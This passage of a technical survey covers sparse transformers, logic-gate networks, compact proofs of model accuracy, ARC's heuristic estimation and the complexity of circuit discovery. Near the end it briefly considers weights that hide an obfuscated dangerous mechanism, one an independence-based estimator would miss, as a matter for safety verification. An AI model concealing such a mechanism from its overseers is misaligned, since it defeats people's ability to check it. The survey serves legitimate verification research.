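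Another test used unfinished sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". If the two people always have different genders, a circuit can succeed by reading the first name, or by reading the second and choosing the opposite pronoun. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% even when both people had the same gender, so it can't have relied only on the second method. Yet many of the 77 successful searches found circuits that almost always failed when the genders matched.

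The replication set each removed node to zero rather than to an average, because this gave smaller circuits. Its author suspects that averages would have been more faithful but would have required about 100 more nodes for matching a pronoun to a name. Averages are not a full solution either. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits fail a stricter test, which replaces supposedly irrelevant activations with values from other texts.

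*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in dense models.

### Transformers with few active neurons

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, left the weights unrestricted and limited how many neurons could be active. Their main model has five layers with 8,192 neurons each and learned from short children's stories. For each token, a layer keeps its eight largest activations and sets the others to zero:

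$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}x)).$$

Every 1,000 training steps, neurons that were almost never active got new random weights. Because only a few neurons can be active at once, they tend to specialise. Given a description of a neuron, a language model predicted with 87% accuracy whether new texts would activate it, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss. Guessing would give 50%.

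The main example is the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", which the model continues with "eat" with a probability of 98.3%. Korznikov and colleagues added neurons to a circuit one at a time and measured

$$F = \frac{P_{\text{circuit}}(\text{eat})}{P_{\text{full}}(\text{eat})}, \qquad C = \frac{P_{\text{removed}}(\text{eat})}{P_{\text{full}}(\text{eat})}.$$

The first score, faithfulness ($F$), uses the probability after setting every neuron outside the circuit to zero. The second ($C$) uses the probability after setting the circuit's neurons to zero, so lower is better. With 11 neurons, $F$ was about 0.95 and $C$ about 0.2. The circuit alone therefore gave "eat" a probability of about 94%, and the model without the circuit gave it about 19%. Removing 11 random neurons changed almost nothing.

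Some of the 11 neurons respond to the words "for", "something" and "to", some respond to hungry or named characters, and some promote verbs such as "eat". The circuit is less complete than this suggests because it contains only MLP neurons. The attention heads, which carry information about Jack's hunger to the end of the sentence, all stay active. Only about 400 of the model's 40,960 neurons can be active over a ten-token prompt, which also makes it less surprising that 11 are enough.

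For 14 of 15 further prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reached a faithfulness of 0.95. Counting the first example, the median circuit had 12 neurons. Three neurons were enough for a sentence ending in "mirror", but removing them left 90% of the original probability. Other pathways could produce the same answer, as with quote closing in Somani's model.

### What a solver would have to add

The results for both kinds of transformer are ablation measurements, not proofs. A solver would add little on a domain small enough to list, such as Somani's 1,280 prompts, but would be useful on a larger one, such as every prompt in which a character is hungry and looks for something. Somebody would have to define that domain and state what must hold on it, for example that "eat" remains the most likely word. The solver would then have to compare the circuit with the full model on every input, as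 Hadad and colleagues did for small image networks.

Limiting the number of active neurons doesn't necessarily make verification easier. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* lists top-k selection among the operations that solvers can express exactly, but there are about $5 \times 10^{26}$ ways to choose eight neurons out of 8,192. A narrow domain rules out most of them, but the solver has to prove this. Each neuron's exact formula also involves every other neuron in the layer, because a neuron with a weighted sum of 3, for example, outputs 3 if it is among the top eight and 0 otherwise.

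Sparse weights shorten each neuron's formula more directly. But the OpenAI models also use a milder form of top-k selection, and both designs keep softmax attention and normalization, which are hard for solvers.

### Networks made of logic gates

In *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2022) trained networks that have no weights once training ends. Each neuron takes two bits as input and applies a logic gate such as AND or XOR. Two bits have four possible combinations, and a gate can output 0 or 1 for each, so there are $2^4 = 16$ possible gates. The wiring is random and fixed, and training only selects each neuron's gate.

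Gradient descent needs quantities that change smoothly, so training uses a continuous version of the network. Values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and each gate treats its inputs as the probabilities of independent events. For inputs $a$ and $b$, AND becomes $ab$, OR becomes $a + b - ab$, and XOR becomes $a + b - 2ab$. Each neuron outputs a weighted average of all 16 gates,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{16} p_i f_i(a,b), \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{w_i}}{\sum_j e^{w_j}},$$

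and training adjusts the 16 numbers $w_i$. Afterwards, each neuron keeps only the gate with the largest $p_i$. On handwritten digits, this conversion changed the accuracy by less than 0.1%.

Consider a network with three gates:

$$g = A \wedge B, \qquad h = \neg A \wedge C, \qquad y = g \vee h.$$

The network computes "if A, then B, otherwise C". Suppose that at the end of training the last neuron gives OR a weight of 0.9 and AND a weight of 0.1. For inputs of 1, 1 and 0, $g$ is 1 and $h$ is 0, so the neuron outputs $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9$. After conversion, the neuron outputs 1.

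The continuous network can behave differently from the final network it is converted into. If A is 0.5 and the other inputs are 1, then $g$ and $h$ are both 0.5, and the continuous OR gives 0.75. But the final network outputs 1 whether A is 0 or 1. The results differ because the continuous OR treats $g$ and $h$ as independent, although they can never both be 1. A proof should therefore be about the final network.

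A satisfiability (SAT) solver looks for true-or-false values that meet a list of conditions. Each gate in the example becomes three conditions:

| Gate | Conditions |
|---|---|
| $g = A \wedge B$ | $\neg g \vee A$, $\;\neg g \vee B$, $\;g \vee \neg A \vee \neg B$ |
| $h = \neg A \wedge C$ | $\neg h \vee \neg A$, $\;\neg h \vee C$, $\;h \vee A \vee \neg C$ |
| $y = g \vee h$ | $\neg g \vee y$, $\;\neg h \vee y$, $\;\neg y \vee g \vee h$ |

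To prove that $y$ is 1 whenever B and C are both 1, we add the negation, which says that B and C are 1 and $y$ is 0. Since $y$ is 0, $g$ and $h$ must be 0. Since $g = 0$ and B = 1, A must be 0. But since $h = 0$ and C = 1, A must also be 1. This is a contradiction, so the claim holds. The solver didn't have to try the possible values of A.

*Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) uses a SAT encoding to check robustness and fairness over the whole input space, whereas most verifiers for ordinary networks cover only small neighbourhoods. To check fairness, the encoding typically contains two copies of the network whose inputs differ only in a protected attribute, such as sex, and the solver searches for a case where their decisions differ. These networks are easier to encode than conventional ones because each gate reads only two inputs and adds at most four conditions.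 But SAT is NP-hard, so the solver's running time can still grow very quickly with the size of the network.

Logic gates also avoid the rounding problem that Szász and colleagues raised, because operations on bits are exact. The inputs must be bits too, as *From MNIST to ImageNet* (2025) notes, so a proof about changes in pixel brightness also has to cover the step that turns brightness into bits.

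### Why transparent gates can form an opaque network

A single gate is easy to understand, but its label doesn't fully describe its role, which depends on the gates around it. In the example, replacing the last OR with XOR would change nothing, because the two gates differ only when both inputs are 1, and that never happens there. In a larger network, finding which combinations of inputs a gate can receive may require a solver.

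Random wiring makes interpretation harder. A first-layer gate might compute the XOR of two unrelated pixels, which doesn't correspond to any visual concept, and the next layer combines it with another such result. Each class has a group of output bits, perhaps 100, and the network picks the class with the most ones. No single bit has to be decisive, so an explanation may have to cover a large part of the network. A SAT solver can still prove a property of such a network without producing a description that a person would understand.

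### The price of simpler parts

| | Few weights | Few active neurons | Logic gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested on | Python code | Children's stories | Mostly images and tables |
| Scale | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | Five layers of 8,192 neurons | 61 million gates |
| Performance or cost | 100 to 1,000 times the compute of a dense model with similar ability | Eight times as many neurons as a dense model with the same loss | 86.29% accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs |
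| Evidence | Ablation | Ablation | SAT-based checks of robustness and fairness |

The logic-gate figures for scale and accuracy come from *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2024). Good conventional networks exceed 95% on the same photographs. Each gate takes up to four conditions to encode for a SAT solver, so a network of 61 million gates could take up to 244 million.

Making logic-gate networks larger doesn't reliably make them better. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues, 2026) reports that extra depth reduced accuracy in earlier designs, and attributes this to the way training represents each gate. *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that wider networks learned increasingly similar groups of gates. The average difference between groups, by the paper's measure, fell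 from 3.05 to 1.86 as the width grew fourfold. Choosing which groups to use for each input raised both diversity and accuracy.

Much of the inefficiency of weight-sparse transformers comes from hardware. Graphics chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, so scattered zeros save them little time. Gao and colleagues expect that such models will never be as efficient as dense ones and are unlikely to match the abilities of the best models.

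The Sparse Transformer's trade-off seems milder. From 35 small models, Korznikov and colleagues estimate that cutting the active neurons from 64 to eight requires a layer only about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss. But the specialisation was lost when they trained a dense layer with an eighth as many neurons to imitate a sparse one. Each dense neuron drew mainly on about 150 of the original neurons.

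Changing only the operations that are hard for solvers to handle harms performance less. The replacements in *Towards Verifiable Transformers* raised perplexity by about 7% on the main dataset with no normalization, or by up to 22% with BandNorm. These changes make a model easier to encode but don't make its circuits small. The bracket circuit, for example, included all 144 attention heads. A transformer with provable circuits may therefore need both sparse connections and operations that solvers can handle easily.

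Gao and colleagues also tried to apply sparse circuits to an existing dense model by training a sparse model alongside it, with learned maps called bridges that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for quote type and translated that change back, the dense model became much more likely to predict a single quote where a double quote was correct. This suggests that the two models represent quotes in related ways. But a proof about the sparse model would apply to the dense one only if someone could also bound the bridges' errors.

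## Using an understood mechanism to shorten a proof

The networks in the last section are easier to verify because of how researchers trained them. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) instead uses knowledge of how ordinary trained networks work to shorten proofs about them. This also tests that knowledge, because somebody who understands a network should be able to prove how well it performs with less computation than trying every input.

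### Proofs that run on the weights

The theorems have the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{(l,t)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[f(l, M(t))] \ge b,$$

where $t$ is an input, $l$ is the correct answer, $M$ is the network and $f$ scores its output. In the experiments, $f$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and all inputs are equally likely. The number $b$ is then a lower bound on the network's accuracy. Such a theorem covers the whole input space, but it allows exceptions, so a bound of 95% is compatible with serious failures on the other 5%.

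Each proof combines a program with a mathematical argument. The program reads the network's weights and outputs a number. The argument shows that this number never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. If the researchers have misunderstood the network, the bound is low but still valid.

The argument that the program's bound is valid is short and applies to every network of the same design, so nearly all of the proof's length is the record of running the program. Gross and colleagues therefore measure length by the number of arithmetic operations, and tightness by dividing the bound by the true accuracy. A program that always outputs 0 gives the shortest proof and the loosest bound, while one that runs the network on every input gives a perfect bound but the longest proof.

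### Finding the largest of four numbers

The main example is a small transformer that reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. It has one attention head and no MLP neurons. Gross and colleagues trained it with 151 random seeds, and the average accuracy was 99.92%.

Ignoring the order of the numbers, which has little effect, the logits at the last position are

$$\sum_j A_j\, v(t_j) + u(t_{\text{last}}).$$

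Here $A_j$ is the share of attention that goes to number $t_j$, $v(t_j)$ is what the head copies from it, and $u(t_{\text{last}})$ is the last number's direct effect on the output.

The head attends most to large numbers. Raising a number by 1 raises its attention score by about 1.24, which multiplies its attention by $e^{1.24}$, or about 3.4. Given 50, 49, 48 and 47, the head puts about 71% of its attention on 50. If the other three numbers are all 46 or lower, 50 gets about 98%. Copying from a number mainly raises that number's logit, except for some numbers below about 7. The direct effect is small.

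The brute-force proof runs the model on all $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) sequences. Each piece of the mechanism lets the proof skip some of them.

**Mixed sequences.** Let $m$ be the largest number and $w$ a wrong answer. Write $d(t)$ for how much copying $t$ favours $w$ over $m$, $u$ for how much the direct effect does, and $e(t)$ for the exponential of $t$'s attention score. Since the attention shares add up to 1, $w$ can match or beat $m$ only if

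$$\sum_j e(t_j)\,[d(t_j) + u] \ge 0.$$

Each number contributes its own term to this sum. In the sequence 50, 20, 30, 10, if the terms for 20 and 30 were large enough to make $w$ win, then using the larger of the two terms twice would also make it win. So if the model is right on 50, 20, 20, 10 and on 50, 30, 30, 10, it must also be right on 50, 20, 30, 10. The program therefore needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers, which can be chosen in at most $64^3 = 262,144$ ways.

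Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof. It also assumes the worst possible order of the numbers. It proves an accuracy of 95.3% with about four million times fewer operations than brute force. Some of the loss arises because the program counts a mixed sequence as wrong whenever a simpler related sequence fails.

**Small numbers.** A number far below the largest gets so little attention that it hardly matters what the head copies from it. For each combination of largest and last number, the program uses a gap, typically between 1 and 5. If the remaining numbers are at least that far below the largest, the program assumes the worst case for what the head copies from them, instead of going through them one by one. Finding good gaps can take longer than the brute-force proof, but only checking them counts towards the proof's length. For the model studied most closely, this step leaves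 about 6.9% of sequences unproven.

To save more work, the program bounds different parts of the model separately, but like interval arithmetic, this ignores how the parts vary together. Suppose one quantity is 10 when $y = 1$ and 0 when $y = 2$, while another is about −10 when $y = 1$ and about 0 when $y = 2$. Their sum is always about 0, but the sum of their separate minimums is about −10. The remedy is to move the second quantity's average for each $y$ into the first before taking minimums, which raised the bound from 34.9% to 70.2%.

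The attention scores form a 64-by-64 table, with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number that can receive attention. A standard decomposition splits the table into simple patterns, ordered by strength. The strongest pattern, in which larger numbers score higher whatever the last number is, was about 620 times as strong as the next. The program can use this pattern alone and bound the error from ignoring the rest.

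| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic (small numbers, averages) | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, one attention pattern | $2^{22}$ | 67.5% |
| Same, with a cheaper bound on the leftover attention | $2^{21}$ | 31.6% |

The proofs in the last two rows save no computation for a model this size. They would reduce the computation needed to check the attention part of larger models, but Gross and colleagues found no short way to check the copying part, which requires multiplying out its matrices.

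### Proof length as a measure of understanding

Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies, counting all combinations of such tricks. They measured how much each strategy leaves unexplained by counting the numbers that its proof treats as arbitrary. Brute force treats the model as a table of 64 logits for each of $64^4$ sequences, or $2^{30}$ numbers. The cubic proof leaves about $2^{14}$ numbers unexplained, mostly in three 64-by-64 tables. Proofs that left less unexplained tended to be shorter.

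The shorter proofs also tended to have worse bounds, because they replace more of the model with simplifications that are not quite true. Among proofs of the same kind, the bound was better for models that fitted the simplification more closely. In the clearest case, an increase of 100 in the ratio of the strongest attention pattern's strength to the second's went with a bound about two percentage points tighter. This relationship explained 41% of the variation between models.

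The benefits are clearer on longer inputs. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 models, including some for sequences of 5, 10 and 20 numbers. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and established accuracies of 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4%. Brute force on 20 numbers would take about $2^{148}$ operations, roughly $2^{70}$ times as many as training GPT-3.

### Errors without structure

The simplifications leave small errors, and the proof has to bound their combined effect. A hundred errors of size 0.1 add up to 10 if they all have the same sign, but usually to around 1 if their signs are random. To prove a bound below 10, we have to show that the signs are not all the same. Checking every sign would show this, but a short proof is supposed to avoid that kind of work.

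Gross and colleagues call these leftovers structureless errors and identify them as the main obstacle to short proofs. In their model, the table of attention scores is a product of four matrices. After they removed the strongest patterns, the rest looked like noise. They needed to know how much this noise could change the difference between two attention scores in the same row. For comparison, increasing a number by 1 changes its score by about 7.

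| Method | Largest possible effect | Equivalent difference between numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the matrices and look (exact) | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Best cheap bound | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Multiply together the most that each matrix can stretch a vector | 43 | 6 |
| Bound the differences one matrix at a time | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply together the overall sizes of the matrices | 2,732 | 390 |

The real noise is weak enough that the head can still distinguish 49 from 50. The last bound allows for noise so strong that the head might not distinguish 0 from 63, so a proof that relied on this bound would establish nothing. Each bound is correct, but the looser ones allow for the four matrices amplifying one another's errors as much as possible.

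Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up. The noise in this model was also not completely random. When they replaced the leftover entries with random numbers of similar size, the largest effect averaged 1.31, about four standard deviations below the real value of 1.85.

### Neurons that add up rectangles

*Modular addition without black-boxes*, a follow-up by Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), extended the method to MLP neurons. Its transformer adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing by 59, so 40 and 30 give 11. Earlier work had found that such networks represent a number $a$ as an angle $ka$, where $k$ is a multiple of $2\pi/59$, so subtracting 59 doesn't change the position on the circle. But nobody had explained how the ReLU neurons combine the angles, except by running them on every input.

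Yip and colleagues found that each neuron has a characteristic angle $\phi$. Apart from scaling, it computes $\mathrm{ReLU}[\cos(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi)]$ and adds this to the logit for answer $c$ with weight $\cos(kc + 2\phi)$. The angles are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so the sum over neurons approximates the area under a curve, with one rectangle per neuron. The exact area is

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}[\cos(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi)]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(k(a+b-c)),$$

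which is largest when $c$ is the right answer.

This turns a question about neurons into a standard one about numerical integration. The ReLU has a linear part that is easy to handle separately, and without it the curve's slope never exceeds 2. A rectangle of width $w$ whose height matches the curve at the rectangle's midpoint therefore gives the area under the curve with an error of at most $w^2/2$. With $n$ equal rectangles around the circle, the total error is at most $2\pi^2/n$. The calculation needs one pass over the neurons and covers every $a$, $b$ and $c$.

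For the main model, the method proved that the error was at most 48% to 70% of the area's typical size, depending on $k$, while the actual error was 3% to 5%. Most of the difference comes from the rectangles overlapping in some places and leaving gaps in others. These errors partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues found no efficient way to prove by how much. The bound also covers only the neurons' approximation of the integral, so it doesn't establish how many sums the whole model gets right.

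### Proofs as a test of competing explanations

A proof can also help researchers choose between explanations. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects form the group $S_5$. Several teams trained networks to take two rearrangements and output the result of doing one after the other. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) concluded that the networks represent rearrangements as matrices and multiply them. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) recreated the set-up and reached a different explanation based on cosets, which are classes of rearrangements that a neuron treats alike.

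*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) proposed an explanation that combines the two. The matrices shuffle a small set of points, for example five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of these points and can lower the logits of candidate answers. For the right answer, the largest penalties would come from pairs in which both points are the same, but the ReLU outputs 0 for exactly those pairs, which removes the penalties.

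Their verifier turns an explanation into a bound in four steps:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network.
2. For each input, find a lower bound on the idealised network's margin for the right answer.
3. Find an upper bound on how much smaller the real network's margin could be.
4. Count the inputs for which the idealised margin is larger than this difference.

If the idealised margin is 5 and the difference is at most 3, the real network's margin is at least 2, so it still gives the right answer. Under the new explanation, the idealised network has the same margin for all 14,400 inputs, so one run is enough for the second step.

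Wu and colleagues tested 100 networks. Trying every input took 2.20 seconds on average, and their proof took 0.75 seconds. The proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 networks but guaranteed nothing for about half, and the average bound was 50.4%. The coset explanation gave a bound of 0% for every network.

Wu and colleagues examined the networks with poor bounds and found that many deviated from the proposed mechanism. Some, for example, lacked the neurons for certain pairs of points. Among the 55 networks without such deviations, the average bound was 91.7%. The researchers looked for the deviations after seeing the poor bounds, so this figure is not an independent test of the explanation.

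Ablation-style experiments had not exposed the weakness of the coset explanation. When Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network for which the explanation could not be true, the results still appeared to support it. But they caution that the bound of 0% may reflect the choices made in turning the informal explanation into a verifier, and that a more skilful translation might have given a better bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to assess how accurate and simple an explanation is, whatever method produced it.

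### Automating the explanation

People had to work out each of these proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to build a proof from a crosscoder, a second network that reconstructs the activations of several layers from a single set of learned features. The proof follows the features from layer to layer and bounds the error at each step.

Treating features separately is one source of error, because a neuron responds to the sum of its inputs. Suppose one feature contributes 3 to a ReLU neuron and another contributes −2. Separately they would produce 3 and 0, for a total of 3, but together they produce 1. A proof that treats them separately has to allow for this error of 2.

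In ordinary crosscoders for a small language model trained on children's stories, the strongest feature accounted for an average of only 30% of the total size of the contributions to a neuron. Penalising interactions during training raised this to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. In one layer, keeping only the strongest feature for each neuron and token preserved 63% of the full crosscoder's performance with a moderate penalty, compared with 10% without the penalty. The method gave meaningful bounds for single MLP layers, but not for the whole model.

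### Estimating instead of proving

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the original work on compact proofs, regards the results as a reason to give up on proof for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof has to allow for every possible interaction between parts of a network, including those unrelated to the behaviour in question. Ruling out these interactions means proving that structure is absent, which is notoriously hard. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although there is no known reason to expect otherwise.

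ARC's alternative is a heuristic explanation, which assumes that quantities are independent unless somebody has pointed out a connection. The basic idea comes from *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022). For example, the three-gate network from the last section computes $y = g \vee h$, with $g = A \wedge B$ and $h = \neg A \wedge C$. On random inputs, $g$ and $h$ are each 1 a quarter of the time. If we assume they are independent, we estimate that $y$ is 1 with probability $1 - 0.75^2 = 43.75\%$. Once somebody points out that $g$ and $h$ can never both be 1, the estimate rises to $0.25 + 0.25 = 50\%$, which is exact. The first estimate was reasonable given what we knew, but it was not a bound in either direction.

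Interpretability researchers already reason this way. When they find that an early curve-detecting neuron feeds a later one, they normally assume that no other neuron cancels the signal, which a proof would have to show. ARC also applied the approach to the model that finds the largest number. Its explanation roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the errors instead of bounding them. The resulting accuracy estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were.

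### Surprise accounting

Without a proof, we need another way to tell whether an explanation is any good. ARC suggests measuring how surprising the behaviour remains once we have the explanation, and adding the surprise of the explanation itself:

$$\text{total} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise of the behaviour given the explanation}.$$

An event with probability $p$ has a surprise of $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit. The two parts play the same roles as the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound, but we can add them because both are in bits.

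Consider the circuit

$$(A \wedge B) \vee (\neg A \vee \neg B),$$

which outputs 1 for all four possible inputs. With no explanation, each output could have been 0 or 1, so the total surprise is 4 bits. Now suppose we notice that the last gate is an OR. That costs 1 bit, because it could have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs outputs 1 three quarters of the time, so four 1s in a row now have a surprise of $4\log_2(4/3) = 1.66$ bits. The total falls to 2.66 bits.

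The full explanation is that the right half of the circuit is the negation of the left half. We show this by comparing the halves piece by piece, using 1 bit for each match. Two bits cover the inputs, which have a NOT only on the right. One bit covers the wires into the last gate, which have no NOT on either side, and one covers matching the AND on the left with the OR on the right. With the bit for the last gate, the explanation takes 5 bits and leaves no surprise.

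ARC's own example is a larger circuit of the same kind with eight inputs:

| Explanation | Two inputs | Eight inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 bits | 256 bits |
| The last gate is an OR | 2.66 bits | 107.25 bits |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 4.77 bits | 107.17 bits |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 5 bits | 23 bits |

The full explanation scores by far the best for eight inputs but worst for two, because a table of four rows is too short to be worth explaining. The pattern of NOT gates brings little or no net benefit by itself, but the full explanation depends on it. A search that kept only changes that immediately improved the score could therefore miss good explanations.

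The full explanation is also a proof that the output is always 1, but ARC doesn't expect explanations in general to be proofs. For a circuit that computes a cryptographic hash function, the best explanation may be that its outputs look random.

### Estimates for random networks

Finding a general rule for such estimates has been difficult. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) ended by proposing to model the distribution of a network's activations instead. ARC has since adopted the more concrete goal of estimating how often a model would do something catastrophic, which random sampling does extremely slowly if such events are rare (ARC, *Competing with sampling*).

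The main result so far is for networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to estimate a network's average output over random inputs without running the network on any of them. For one ReLU neuron whose weighted sum follows a standard normal distribution, a textbook calculation gives an average output of $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.399. An average over 100 random samples would typically be off by about 0.06.

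For a whole network, the method passes a description of the activations from layer to layer. The description starts with averages, variances and the relationships between pairs of neurons. More accurate versions add terms for how far the distribution departs from a normal one. With $n$ neurons per layer and a target error of $\varepsilon$, the running time grows as $n/\varepsilon^2$, compared with $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ for sampling. The theorem applies to networks with polynomial activation functions and a fixed number of layers, when the target error is small enough.

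In experiments with ReLU networks of four hidden layers and 256 neurons per layer, the method sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the operations that sampling did. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the method could also sometimes estimate a probability as small as $0.01/N$ to within 30%, using the computation needed for $N$ samples. Sampling would almost certainly miss such a rare event. However, the method often took longer to run than sampling, because ARC had not optimised it for the hardware.

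The method doesn't yet work for trained networks, where training may have created the kind of connections it ignores. ARC hopes to give the estimator "advice" about these connections and update that advice at each training step. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 overview by one of ARC's researchers, says that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type. In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's new executive director gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes human researchers obsolete. The director thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

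### What is lost without soundness

A wrong explanation weakens the bound in a compact proof, as happened with the cosets, but a heuristic explanation that is wrong gives a wrong estimate, and nothing in the calculation reveals the error. For example, treating the noise in the attention scores as random would have given an estimate of 1.31 for an effect that was really 1.85. That error is harmless, but the same method could underestimate the probability of a dangerous action.

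Heuristic estimates lack even the guarantee that Hoeffding's inequality gives for sampling. That guarantee holds for any network with outputs between 0 and 1, whatever its weights. The theorem for random networks bounds the error only on average over the choice of weights, so the estimate for a particular network could be far off.

This matters most if the network contains structure that is hard to find. Many cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its inputs and outputs. If a model's weights hid a dangerous mechanism this well, an estimator that assumed independence by default would miss it. A sound verifier given the same weights might return a useless bound, but it would not certify the model as safe. To catch such mechanisms, ARC proposes watching the whole training process and recording each piece of structure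 as it forms.

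## How the cost of proof grows with network size

A solver may face $2^k$ cases when $k$ ReLU neurons are undecided, which is about a million cases for 20 neurons and about $10^{30}$ for 100. A computer that checked a billion cases per second would take a millisecond for 20 neurons and about 40 trillion years for 100.

These numbers are upper limits, because many combinations of on and off may never occur. If 100 neurons all take the same single number as input, each one switches at one point on the number line, so there are at most 101 cases. If they take the same two numbers, each one switches along a straight line in the plane, and 100 lines cut the plane into at most 5,051 pieces. But with 100 or more inputs, all $2^{100}$ combinations can occur.

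### Why no general shortcut is known

A clever solver can skip most of the cases for many networks. It probably can't do so for every network, because a fast general verifier would also solve 3-SAT. That problem asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each of which joins three variables or their negations with OR, such as $A \vee B \vee \neg C$. We can turn any such list into a ReLU network:

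1. Give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable.
2. For each condition, add a neuron that detects when the condition fails. For $A \vee B \vee \neg C$ this is $\mathrm{ReLU}(C - A - B)$. On inputs of 0 and 1, it outputs 1 if C is 1 and the others are 0, and it outputs 0 in the other seven cases.
3. For each input $x$, compute $x - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1)$. This is the distance from $x$ to 0 or 1, whichever is closer, so it penalises values in between.
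4. Add up all these results to get the output $y$.

The output $y$ is never negative, and it is 0 exactly when every input is 0 or 1 and every condition holds. The claim that $y$ is always positive is therefore true exactly when no choice of 0s and 1s satisfies every condition. The network needs only one hidden layer, with one neuron per variable and one per condition.

Computer scientists call an algorithm fast if it runs in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. The class NP contains the problems whose solutions are fast to check. Finding a counterexample is in NP because, given a list of which neurons are on, a standard method for linear constraints quickly finds a matching counterexample or shows that there is none. 3-SAT is NP-complete, meaning that it is in NP and a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for everything else in NP.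 The construction above shows that finding a counterexample is NP-complete too. The opposite problem, proving that no counterexample exists, is coNP-complete.

No one knows whether NP-complete problems have fast algorithms, which is the P versus NP question. Bill Gasarch gives two reasons to believe they don't in his blog post *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The first is that many people have looked for such an algorithm without success. The second, which he finds more compelling, is that a fast algorithm for any one NP-complete problem would make every problem in NP easy.

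### Which questions about circuits are hard

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) works out how much computation it takes to answer many questions that researchers ask about the neurons of an MLP.

One easy question is which neurons respond to one finite set of inputs and not to another. Suppose we have some images with dogs and some without, and want every neuron whose activation reaches a threshold on all of the dog images and none of the others. We run each image through the network once and compare the activations with the threshold, which takes polynomial time. But the result covers only those images. Proving that a neuron stays below the threshold on every input in some region is still a verification problem.

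Finding a small circuit is harder. The problem is to decide, for one input and a size limit, whether some circuit within the limit gives the network's output when everything else is set to zero. Checking a proposed circuit takes a single run, but a network of 1,000 neurons has about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ different groups of ten. Adolfi and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete.

If the circuit must match the network on all inputs, checking even one proposed circuit means showing that no input makes their outputs differ. The problem is to decide whether there is a circuit such that, for every input, the outputs agree. Problems of this form make up a class called $\Sigma_2^p$, and this one is among the hardest in it. The version for one input translates efficiently into a SAT problem, for which good solvers exist, but the version for all inputs has no such translation unless $\Sigma_2^p$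 equals NP, the class of problems that translate efficiently into SAT. Adolfi and colleagues think this difference in difficulty partly explains why circuits that pass tests on a dataset so often fail outside it.

| Question | One input | All inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Does a circuit of limited size reproduce the output? | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Can removing a limited number of neurons change the output? | NP-complete | At least as hard as NP |
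| Does the output survive every removal of up to $k$ neurons from a given group? | coNP-complete | At least as hard as coNP |
| How many circuits of limited size reproduce the output? | As hard as counting the solutions of a SAT problem | At least as hard |
| Which circuit reproduces the output and has one neuron it cannot lose? | Polynomial | Open |

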